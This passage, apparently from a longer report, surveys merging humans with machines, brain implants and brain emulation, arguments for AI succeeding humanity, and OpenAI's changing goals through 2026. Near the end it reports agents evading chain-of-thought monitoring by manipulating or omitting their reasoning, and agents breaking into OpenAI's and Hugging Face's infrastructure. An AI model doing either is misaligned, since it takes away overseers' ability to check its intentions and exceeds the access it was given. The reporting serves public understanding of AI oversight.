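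### The case for merging

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil set dates for the merging of humans and machines. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. He expected the singularity in 2045, when non-biological intelligence would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence was in 2005. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). R&D World cites his remark to *The Guardian* that intelligence will "expand a millionfold" by 2045.

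Kurzweil expected the merger to begin in the 2030s, when robots the size of blood cells would enter the brain through its capillaries, exchange signals with neurons and connect the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, to remote computers. Like Hutter, he thought the artificial part of such a mind would eventually do nearly all the thinking. He still called the result human because it would develop from people step by step.

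He discussed at length a difficulty with uploading. If a machine scanned his brain and built a copy, the copy would be someone else, since he would still be there to meet it. If surgeons replaced his brain one small part at a time, he would expect to remain himself, yet the result would be the same as the copy. He answered that a person is a continuing pattern, like the shape water makes as it flows past rocks. This explains why he preferred a gradual merger, but a reader who thinks a copy is a different person can fairly ask why copying slowly should help.

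Software alone could make Kurzweil's 2029 prediction come true, but his date for the merger also depends on devices that nobody has built and years of trials in people. He now advises Subsense, a Californian start-up that wants to send charged nanoparticles into the brain through the nose and control them with magnetic coils in a headset. At the event that announced his role, the company displayed a non-working mock-up of the headset, according to International Business Times Australia's *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface*.

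Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in *The Merge* (2017) that humans should merge with machines to avoid a conflict with them. He wrote that if two species both want to dominate the planet and only one can, they will fight, so a merge is "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, he guessed, humans might be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. He thought the merge had already begun, because phones and social media feeds steer what people do while people improve the algorithms behind them. He suggested it could go further through electrodes in the brain, or simply through everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot.

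The argument cannot support all these forms of merging equally, because they are so different. Altman wanted "one team" whose members care about one another, but an electrode carries signals and does not give people and machines the same interests. Humans already have the same kind of brain and still fight wars. The argument also depends on the assumption that a superhuman AI would want to dominate. Altman still wrote in a 2025 essay that "the merge happens slowly", according to TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*.

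Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, has often said that people with phones are already cyborgs, limited by how slowly they can get information out of their heads with their thumbs. At Neuralink's public launch in 2019, he said that even a benign AI would leave people behind, and that a fast connection to the brain would give them the option of going along with it. He said the implant would not be mandatory.

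### What implants can do

Neuralink's device is about the size of a US quarter. A surgeon removes a small circle of skull, and a robot sews fine threads carrying electrodes into the part of the brain that controls movement. When the patient tries to move a hand, the electrodes pick up the activity of nearby neurons, and software uses it to move a cursor. In January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, paralysed from the neck down by a swimming accident, became the first person to receive the device. The journalist Ashlee Vance calls him "the closest thing we have to a cyborg" in *The Merge*, a *LIFE* magazine story with the same title as Altman's essay.

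By January 2026 Neuralink had 21 participants. Trials are open in four countries, and Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) collects the results the company has announced. Some of the threads in Arbaugh's brain had pulled out of place, and after changes to the procedure the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 patients. Several participants could control a cursor at 8 to 10 bits a second, the average for an able-bodied person using a mouse. Some could type up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. Neuralink says it has recorded no serious harm from the device, but all these figures come from the company itself.

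Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes a trial in which one participant typed 22 words a minute and got 1.6 per cent of the words wrong, about the same error rate as an able-bodied typist.

On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that American regulators would let it begin a "pivotal" trial of its brain implant, the kind of trial that can support an application to sell a device, in people with the paralysing disease ALS. By then it had worked with more than 30 participants. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, stresses that the regulators approved the trial, not the implant. Across all companies and universities, only about a hundred people worldwide had received an implanted brain interface by October 2026, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de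 Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026).

One participant has used the implant to instruct an AI agent, Grok, to carry out tasks on a computer. He also telephoned his wife in a synthetic voice. According to Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026), Neuralink tested these prototypes with one person and has published no figures on their speed, accuracy or reliability. The implant does a great deal for a man who cannot speak. But it lets him send an AI the same instructions that other people can speak at about 150 words a minute, and his thinking remains separate from the machine's.

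The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister think that a faster connection to computers would not let people communicate faster. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), they collected measurements of tasks such as typing, solving Rubik's cubes and playing video games, and concluded that people think and act at about 10 bits a second. If the limit is thought itself rather than the speed of our thumbs, a telephone would serve Musk as well as a brain interface. Supporters of merging can answer that the senses take in far more than 10 bits a second, and that an interface might reach that earlier stage. Nobody has shown that a computer could use the information there, or send back anything a person would experience as their own thought.

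Altman's start-up, Merge Labs, wants a much wider connection to the brain without putting wires in its tissue. It raised $252 million from OpenAI and others in January 2026. OpenAI said in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) that such interfaces would let anyone "seamlessly interact with AI", and that Altman was a co-founder in a personal capacity.

The plan combines ultrasound with engineered proteins. Electrodes detect only nearby neurons and reach a few millimetres into the brain, whereas ultrasound passes through many centimetres and can resolve details a tenth of a millimetre across. Ultrasound does not detect a neuron's electrical signal, so the proteins would attach to neurons and change in a way that ultrasound can pick up. A gene therapy would probably have to deliver them, but none yet spreads widely enough through the brain, and a dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands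 of dollars or more. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, the source of these details, says that most of the technology does not yet exist in usable form. One co-founder, Alex Blania, told the site that the work "will probably take many years".

### How close anyone is to copying a brain

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* divides uploading into two largely independent problems, scanning a particular brain in enough detail and knowing how to make the scan run. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches what a brain does, from an emulation, which does so through the same internal processes. A program that perfectly imitated someone's conversation would be a simulation, and would not preserve the person in Kurzweil's sense.

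| Animal | Neurons | State of the wiring map |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 | Complete, for about ten sets of data |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | Complete, for a female brain and a male nervous system |
| Mouse | about 70 million | One cubic millimetre of the cortex, with about 120,000 neurons |
| Human | about 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the brain |

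Nobody has yet recorded the activity of a whole brain, neuron by neuron, in any animal. Zanichelli and colleagues say that recordings have covered about 80 per cent of the brain in young zebrafish and about half the neurons in the roundworm, usually for minutes or hours and too slowly to catch individual signals.

The cost of mapping has fallen quickly. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) puts it at about $16,000 a neuron in 1986 and forecasts that it will approach $1 by 2030. At $1 a neuron, a map of one human brain would cost $86 billion. But in *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons reports a 2023 estimate that having people correct the computer's tracing errors for a mouse brain would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 a neuron. The $1 forecast therefore depends on software taking over most of that correction. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that running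 a model of the human brain would take about 10^19 operations a second. That is at least a thousand times the estimates Hutter took from Kurzweil, though Kurzweil allowed for a much higher figure if the aim was to copy a particular person.

Flies show how much is missing even with a complete map. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly, and showed a virtual insect that walked, cleaned its head, turned toward a smell and ate. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper *Troitsky Variant*, explains what lay behind a model of this kind:

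1. Researchers took from the map which neurons connect and how many contacts each pair shares.
2. They predicted from the images, by machine learning, whether each contact excites or inhibits its neighbour.
3. They treated each neuron as a leaky container that fills with current, fires at a threshold and empties.
4. They gave every neuron the same threshold and timing, because nobody can measure these for each cell.

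When the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread to the neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts, as it does in a hungry fly. They tested other predictions in living flies, and some held while others failed. The map does not record how strong each contact is or how it changes with learning, so the model contains nothing that one particular fly had learned.

In September 2026 Google and the Janelia Research Campus released a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, with more than 166,000 neurons, and hobbyists soon had it playing video games. One demonstration hit the targets in a rhythm game, but its maker said he had overtrained it on one piece of music and it made little use of visual input. Mineault (2026) concluded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". A human brain has about half a million times as many neurons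 as that map. The Allen Institute (2025) helped simulate a whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons, on one of the world's fastest supercomputers, but there is no complete map of a mouse brain for such a model to copy.

### Mind children and artilects

Some researchers saw uploading as only a stage. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described a robot surgeon removing a conscious patient's brain layer by layer and replacing each layer with a computer simulation, while the patient presses a button to check that nothing feels different. By the end, the skull is empty and the patient has a new body. But Moravec expected such people to remain in charge only briefly. He thought machines would become humanity's true descendants and leave us behind, while "we, their aged parents, silently fade away".

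Comparing machines to children is flattering to the machines. Parents accept that their children will outlive them because they love the children and because the children would not harm them for an inheritance. Moravec gave no strong reason to expect either condition to hold for machines. He estimated that a $10 million supercomputer would match the brain by 2010 and a $1,000 computer by 2030, so the change would affect people then alive.

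Hugo de Garis, who proposed in the 2007 AGI volume to evolve an artificial brain, expected a war over whether to build godlike machines. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he called these machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects, and imagined them trillions of trillions of times more intelligent than humans. "Cosmists" would want to build them as humanity's greatest achievement, "Terrans" would want to stop them because they might wipe people out, and "Cyborgists" would want to become artilects themselves. De Garis mostly sided with the Cosmists, although he predicted that Terrans would eventually kill to prevent the project and that a war with late twenty-first-century weapons would kill billions. Goertzel, in his own version of cosmism, hoped instead for a transition that people would join.

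His forecast is hard to test, but he addressed a problem that Moravec passed over, which is that if a few people decide to build humanity's replacement, everyone else has a reason to resist.

According to other people's accounts, Google co-founder Larry Page argued at a birthday party for Musk in California that digital life was the natural next step in evolution, and called Musk a "speciesist" for favouring humans. Tegmark recalled the argument in *Life 3.0* (2017), and Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk and *The New York Times* both retold it in 2023. Isaacson dates the party to 2013, while the newspaper dates it to 2015. Musk has also cited the argument as a reason for helping to found OpenAI.

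The accusation is based on an argument against mistreating animals, which is that a creature's species does not by itself decide how much its suffering matters. Applied to machines, this would mean that a conscious computer deserves consideration, but not that humans should let one replace them. Someone who gives humans and machines equal weight has as much reason to object to machines displacing humans as to humans displacing machines.

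### Sutton's argument

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, has made the most explicit recent case for succession. He shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on reinforcement learning. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession* he said that people should prepare for the change instead of fearing it, and he quoted Moravec in support. Two years later he gave the argument in four steps to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*:

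1. Humanity has no government or organisation that can impose a single view, and no consensus about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

He concluded that succession to digital intelligence "or augmented humans" is inevitable. This claim is weaker than it first sounds, because a world run by people with greatly enhanced brains would satisfy it.

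The world has no consensus, but preventing one technology requires much less agreement than running the world. In 1987, governments that agreed on little else signed a treaty that phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. Sutton could answer that those chemicals had substitutes, whereas a country that gave up superintelligence would expect to end up worse off. A ban would also have to be permanent, because his "eventually" sets no time limit on the research.

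That word also makes the claim about understanding intelligence easier to defend. Sutton has put the odds of something resembling AGI at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear*. He may well be right that researchers will come to understand intelligence. But companies have built very capable language models without understanding them, so powerful machines might come first. The order matters because one of Sutton's reasons for welcoming designed minds is that people would know how they work, which they don't with children.

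The step to superintelligence is probably the least doubtful of Sutton's steps. It does not require an intelligence explosion, since slow improvement would be enough. Hutter doubted that humans are already near the top of the intelligence scale, and the physical limits are very distant.

The claim that power goes to the most intelligent is the least secure. Human dominance over chimpanzees supports it, but among humans the cleverest people rarely hold the most power, which depends on armies, property, law and the support of many others. Sutton himself told Patel that most people have no influence over who controls the atom bombs. A defender can reply that humans differ little in intelligence and that a much larger gap would overwhelm human institutions. Even so, intelligence is the ability to reach goals, and a system would still need some goal that power would serve. Yudkowsky and Soares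 argue that almost any goal would do. Sutton needs that argument or one like it, but he did not give one in the interview.

Someone who thinks each of the four steps is 90 per cent likely, given the ones before it, should think the conclusion is about 66 per cent likely (0.9⁴). That is high enough to take succession very seriously, but far from certain.

Inevitability would not make the change good, and Sutton said the outcomes could be good or bad. He had other reasons for thinking positively about it. He described a universe in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life now gives rise to designed entities, which he thought people could choose to see as their offspring. He also considered the present state of the world "pretty bad", which made him open to change.

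Patel objected that kinship with successors is little reassurance, because people would rightly fear handing power to future humans who were Nazis. He wanted to give AI good values, as parents try to do with children. Sutton asked whether there are any values everyone can agree on, and warned against feeling entitled to control the future. But people can agree that their descendants should not kill them without agreeing on all values. Patel and Sutton disagreed largely about how much control the present generation may try to keep, though near the end Sutton accepted an important limit, saying that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people".

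### Sutton's research without succession

*The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), which Sutton wrote with Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski, aims to create long-lived agents that learn continually from their own stream of sensations and rewards. The world is always far more complex than any agent in it, so an agent can never finish learning. The early steps of the twelve-step plan deal with learning to predict from a continuous stream of data without forgetting, and the later ones with planning and with agents that set themselves subproblems.

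In the plan's last step, one agent substantially increases the speed and decision-making capacity of another, which could be a person. The plan calls this intelligence amplification, as Vinge did. So the final product of Sutton's own programme is closer to merging than to succession.

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by Sutton and David Silver of DeepMind, applies the same idea to current AI. They argue that human-written data are running out as a source of progress, so agents should generate their own data by acting and observing the results. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and produced a hundred million more by practising against a proof checker. They suggest that an agent improving someone's health could take its reward from heart rate, sleep and activity, and that the user's feedback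 could adjust the goal. They admit that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene. They also expect an agent that learns from experience to notice when it is causing distress and change its behaviour.

None of this requires anyone to want machines to succeed humans. A hospital could use the health agent for its patients and switch it off at the end of the trial. Sutton's talk outline, *The future of AI*, lists learning from experience as one point and AI as "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" as another. Harvey Mudd College's announcement of his December 2025 lecture, *Thoughts on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives only the technical argument. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes another recent target, a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, roughly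 the power of a human brain.

Succession does not depend on Sutton's programme either, because his four steps would work equally well if some other method produced superintelligence. The two are still weakly connected, since the programme's success would make superintelligence more likely. An agent that learns only from people may have trouble surpassing them, and learning from the world removes that obstacle. Sutton's ambition predates the current boom. In a 2022 keynote for Amii, an Alberta research institute, he urged researchers to understand intelligence well enough "to create (or become) beings of greater intelligence", which covers both succession and merging.

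### Effective accelerationism

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google's parent company, helped start effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement to reach such a future faster. He wrote online as "Beff Jezos" until *Forbes* identified him in December 2023, and he runs the chip company Extropic. The movement's name mocks effective altruism, many of whose members want to slow AI down. Its 2022 founding notes say that e/acc, unlike transhumanism, has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life.

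The notes draw on a physical theory of how life began, in which matter that receives a steady flow of energy tends to arrange itself in ways that absorb and disperse more of it. Verdon and his co-writers infer that the universe favours larger and smarter civilisations, because such civilisations find and use more energy. They think people should go along with this tendency, so they want competition between companies and oppose central control of AI.

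The inference has two gaps. If the tendency is a law, people will follow it whatever they do, so they cannot use it to choose between policies. And if dispersing energy were what mattered, the Sun, which gives off about twenty trillion times as much power as all of humanity uses, would be more valuable than a civilisation. The movement's political arguments, that monopolies are dangerous and that new technology has usually made people richer, do not depend on physics, and they are not reasons to prefer machines to people.

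### Would merging be extinction?

The philosopher Émile Torres calls views like these, including merging, "pro-extinctionist". Torres distinguishes final extinction, in which humans disappear and leave no successors, from terminal extinction, in which they disappear whether or not anything succeeds them. People who find the first horrifying may be content with the second. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* makes the charge against Altman, arguing that if the only way to survive AI is to become software, then humanity avoids extinction by going extinct. It quotes a 2016 interview in which Altman said he would love to have his brain uploaded. Two years later he joined the waiting list of a start-up that hoped to preserve brains for that purpose.

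The charge is strong against universal uploading but weak against implants, since Arbaugh is as human as he was before his operation. Truthdig dismisses the milder forms of merging in Altman's essay, although he listed them himself. It also says that, by Altman's account, anyone who refuses to merge will become a slave, but his 2016 remark that without a merge "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us" describes a world where nobody merges. The Nation (2026) contrasts the essay with Altman's statement in May 2026 that OpenAI wants to build tools for people, "not entities to replace them". He may have changed his mind, or chosen his words for a nervous public.

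Transhumanists reply that a transformation people choose for themselves is not extinction. Biologists similarly distinguish extinction from pseudoextinction, in which a species disappears only because it has evolved into another, and no individual has to die. Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk covers the destruction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or of its potential, so it would not count a successful change into something posthuman. On this view, the survival of persons and of what they value matters even if *Homo sapiens* as a biological category does not.

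The reply works best for a slow change in which each person clearly remains the same person. It is weaker for uploading, where Kurzweil's puzzle about whether the copy is the same person remains unsolved, and it does not address the objection of people who value being human for its own sake. It also depends on everyone having chosen the change.

Truthdig doubts that most people would want to become software, or that the owners of the technology would let the poor join them. Mikhail Shapiro, a founder of Merge Labs, says the company wants as many people as possible to be able to use its device, but its proteins alone would currently cost more than most people could pay. If merged people worked faster and earned more, an implant might become technically optional but hard to do without, as a phone is now.

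An individual's consent also does not cover the effects on others. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* points out that an uploaded person could think very fast, alter their own mind and lose touch with the rest of humanity. Volunteers in Neuralink's trials accept risks to themselves, but the first uploaded person would impose risks on people who never agreed to them. This objection applies more strongly to succession. Sutton wants change to be voluntary, which would seem to give people who do not want successors a veto, or at least a vote, but he thinks no institution could carry out their decision.

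Preventing these changes would also override some people's choices. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, which supports a faster fusion of people and machines, argues that strict limits would require surveillance and coercion on an unprecedented scale. A ban on uploading would stop a dying person from trying it, even with their clear consent.

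## OpenAI: from human-level work to superintelligence

Altman published "The Merge" on his personal blog. His company, OpenAI, has set out its own goal in public documents since 2018. It has always said that its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but what it plans to build has changed. In 2018 it wanted a machine that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, by 2025 it wanted superintelligence, and by 2026 its most urgent project was an AI that does AI research.

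### The Charter

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, when it was still a nonprofit laboratory. The Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Like Gubrud in 1997, OpenAI had in mind machines that could replace people at work, and it did not require the inner life that Pennachin and Goertzel wanted. The definition sets no upper limit, and the Charter does not mention superintelligence. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) described the company's goal as machines "smarter than people". This goes a little beyond the Charter, because a system could outperform accountants, drivers and programmers at their jobs and still be worse than most people at bringing up a child.

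The definition is also hard to apply, because "most" work could mean most jobs or most of the wages paid. Suppose office workers make up 45 per cent of a workforce and earn 60 per cent of its wages. A program that outperformed all of them but could not do physical work would count as AGI only if work were measured by wages.

In its Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI made this promise because it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for safety precautions. It also said it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build AGI.

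The promise left OpenAI to judge whether a rival shared its values and whether the rival was ahead, so OpenAI would never have to act on it while it believed it was in the lead. The Charter also gave OpenAI a reason to stay in the lead, stating that policy and safety advocacy would not be enough and that the company had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities".

### Why OpenAI chose scale

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that the company became convinced around 2017 that computing power drives progress in AI. Several of its projects had kept improving as researchers gave them more computing power. One trained programs by having them play against themselves, another worked on robots, and a third trained networks to model language, which led to the GPT models.

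Engineers train a neural network by making a huge number of small adjustments to it, so nobody needs to know beforehand how to write a program that reasons. More computing power allows a larger network and more adjustments. OpenAI therefore sought far more computing power than it had planned and concentrated on a few lines of research that would keep improving with it. Pachocki writes that this seemed the only way to stay at the frontier and influence the effects of AGI. He regards the algorithms found since then largely as discoveries made along the way, because progress on algorithms tends to go with access to computing power.

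Goertzel had combined many methods in one design, and Wang wanted a theory of intelligence first. Large language models can do far more than either man's software, which supports OpenAI's choice. But the approaches OpenAI dropped never received comparable computing power, so its success does not show how far they could have gone. Pachocki acknowledges a drawback of OpenAI's approach. He describes AI as "grown more than designed", says the results of large training runs sometimes surprise his staff, and expects those results to become harder to interpret as systems improve.

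Computing power on this scale was expensive. In July 2019 OpenAI said that the obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, but that this would change its focus. It decided instead to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft.

### AGI as a contract term

In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the software developer Willison (2026) uses OpenAI's announcements to trace its agreement with Microsoft. For years, the agreement said that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's definition of AGI, which refers to "most economically valuable work", was of little use to lawyers. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that under an undisclosed 2023 agreement between the companies, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total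 profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

This definition is absurd as an account of intelligence, but it makes more sense as protection for investors. It would credit a company with AGI for owning ten dull programs that could each earn $10 billion, but not for building an unprofitable machine that outdid every living scientist. OpenAI had capped its investors' returns, and the clause let Microsoft keep its rights until the technology could earn enough to pay investors up to that cap.

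The clause also gave the companies opposing interests, since OpenAI would gain by declaring AGI early and Microsoft would gain by disputing the declaration. In October OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration. Six months later OpenAI (2026) announced another deal, which removed most of the reasons to declare AGI.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
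| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Exclusive until AGI, and lasting to 2032 | Not exclusive, and lasting to 2032 |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Until 2030, up to a total cap |
| Cloud companies that may serve OpenAI's models to software developers | Microsoft only, with some exceptions, until AGI | Any |

The payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft's business, both took this to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in effect. OpenAI had not declared AGI by then, so no panel had to decide what counted as AGI.

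### Past AGI

Although the contract needed a point at which AGI would count as achieved, OpenAI's public statements increasingly described AGI as a stage on the way to something else. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in early 2023, OpenAI described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", a broader test than economically valuable work. It called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence" and thought progress would probably continue from there. It also wrote of "boundless downside and boundless upside", but "boundless" here describes the stakes, and intelligence itself might still have a limit.

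In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three of OpenAI's founders, defined superintelligence as AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought it conceivable that, within ten years, AI would exceed experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They wanted an international body that could inspect the most advanced projects, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear power. They also suggested that developers might agree to limit the yearly growth in AI capability, which would restrict how fast AI improves but not how capable it eventually becomes.

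The three founders argued for building superintelligence because they expected it to lead to a much better world and thought it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop others from building it. They said that the cost was falling every year, more groups were trying, and a ban would need something like a global surveillance regime. Vinge had made a similar argument in 1993. But even if nobody can stop superintelligence, one more strong competitor would not necessarily make it safer. OpenAI's participation might improve the safety of the leading systems or mainly make everyone hurry.

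In *Reflections*, published in January 2025, Altman recalled that OpenAI's founders had believed AGI was possible and might be the most important technology in history. He wrote that the company was now "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" and was beginning to turn its aim to "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". TIME pointed out that AGI has no universally accepted definition, and the phrase "as we have traditionally understood it" let Altman express confidence without settling on one.

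In June 2025 Altman went further in *The Gentle Singularity*, describing OpenAI as "before anything else" a superintelligence research company. He wrote that nobody yet knew how far AI could go past the human level, "but we are about to find out". The intelligence OpenAI seeks is unbounded in the sense that the company has set no limit on it, though Altman did not claim to know whether a natural limit exists. He also thought a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement had begun, because scientists were using AI tools to build better AI. He distinguished this from the full version, in which an AI would update its own code without people.

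OpenAI's 2025 goal had no endpoint, unlike its 2018 goal, which had one even if it was hard to identify.

### The documents of 2026

The next set of principles mentioned AGI less often. Altman's *Our principles* (2026), published on 26 April 2026, the day before the new Microsoft deal, listed democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* counted 12 uses of "AGI" in the Charter. The new principles are longer but use the term twice. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described the change as less focus on AGI and more on "the power question".

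Altman did not repeat the promise to help a rival that was close to AGI. He wrote that OpenAI expected periods in which it would have to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is a weaker commitment, since OpenAI's competitors would have to wait too. He reserved the right to change the principles and promised to be open about when and why. The Charter was still on the company's website in June.

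That month Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, announced a third phase for OpenAI, after a first devoted to research and a second in which it became a product company. They named three main goals, and in September Pachocki restated them as its "north stars":

1. To navigate the next period of AI progress by building an automated AI researcher, working with it on alignment (getting AI to do the right thing by human standards), and finding ways to keep people involved as AI improves itself.
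2. To deliver the scientific progress and economic growth that very intelligent machines make possible.
3. To give everyone a personal AGI.

The list does not include the word "superintelligence". It describes AGI, which was OpenAI's ultimate goal in 2018, as something each person would own or use. In June the automated researcher was a way to speed up research, which would also help with alignment. By September Pachocki was presenting it as part of getting through a dangerous transition, and he called this goal by far the most urgent of the three.

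OpenAI's tone had also changed. In July Altman had called superintelligent AI "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world" (Fortune, 2026). Pachocki wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. At the end of November OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, according to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026).

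OpenAI was more settled on what should become of humans. Altman and Pachocki wrote that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want", because it would be unfulfilling and dangerous. People would decide what is worth doing, and AI would help them do it. AI is a powerful tool in this future, whereas Altman's 2017 essay had raised the possibility that humans would be a bootloader for digital intelligence.

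### The automated researcher

OpenAI first stated a version of this goal as a safety measure. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company announced a team to solve the alignment of superintelligence within four years, and gave it a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured at that point. The team planned to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it on vast amounts of computing power to work out how to control smarter systems. OpenAI reasoned that people can't reliably supervise machines much more intelligent than themselves. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both the team's leaders resigned.

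The goal returned in a broader form in October 2025, when Altman and Pachocki announced on a livestream that they wanted an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). Briefly's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* quotes a description of the 2028 system as "capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects". By 2026 OpenAI was describing an automated researcher that works under human supervision. It had also widened the research subject from alignment to deep learning in general, so the same system would make AI both safer and more capable.

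In September 2026 OpenAI said it had met the earlier target, an automated research intern. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person a few days. The company expects to have the automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The evidence comes from OpenAI's own records of how its staff use coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs:

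- By mid-August the median member of the research organisation was using more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices outside customers pay. The heaviest tenth each used more than $7,000.
- Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person. Before June their total had been lower than the human one.
- An AI classifier judged that agents' success rates had generally risen between January and July, across tasks of several lengths.
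- Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.
- High-level planning remained a minimal part of what agents produced. Most of the work in January was writing code, and help with technical problems and the monitoring of experiments grew notably afterwards.

The 3.1 days measure running time, so six hours of failed work count as much as six hours of successful work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* accordingly treats the figure as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not of how many researchers they could replace. The figure for interventions is more informative. It does not contradict the claim, since an intern works under direction, but it covers only tasks of at most one working day, while the definition includes tasks of several days. OpenAI also left out sessions whose outcome its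 classifier could not determine.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) complained that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. OpenAI acknowledges that its methods are preliminary and that the pace of research probably won't match these figures. It says companies should have to track such progress publicly, which would let outsiders compare companies but would not by itself provide independent evaluation.

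OpenAI's goal shapes its research priorities. Pachocki writes that the company could probably make its models better at mathematical research by focusing on it more, but it considers recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research more urgent. A company that mainly wanted scientific results would have good reason to choose differently, since AI can do mathematical research without a laboratory.

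OpenAI could build coding agents without any ambition beyond human level, because customers pay for them. Its decision to use its best systems to improve its own research is harder to explain by customer demand, although a firm that wanted only profits might also do it to stay ahead. Pachocki says that research toward self-improvement is the only way to remain at the frontier, but adds that this does not mean he thinks researchers collectively should greatly accelerate the field. So OpenAI is following a course that its chief scientist would not necessarily recommend to the whole field, in the kind of race its Charter warns about.

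The research has also weakened one of the company's main safety methods. OpenAI's reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If engineers reward only the result and not these steps, the model has no direct incentive to keep a bad intention out of them, and people or other programs can check for one. Pachocki says this monitoring works less and less well. Agents now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI has to supervise those messages. Agents are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing any of it down.

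Restrictions have slowed parts of the programme. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had broken into its research infrastructure and that of Hugging Face, whose site developers use to share AI models. It then paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on its strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, and the computing power devoted to models of that class fell by 59.2 per cent in a week. Researchers moved much of their work to other models, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall. OpenAI concludes that any discussion about slowing AI has to cover where the spare computing power goes.

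### The case for abundance

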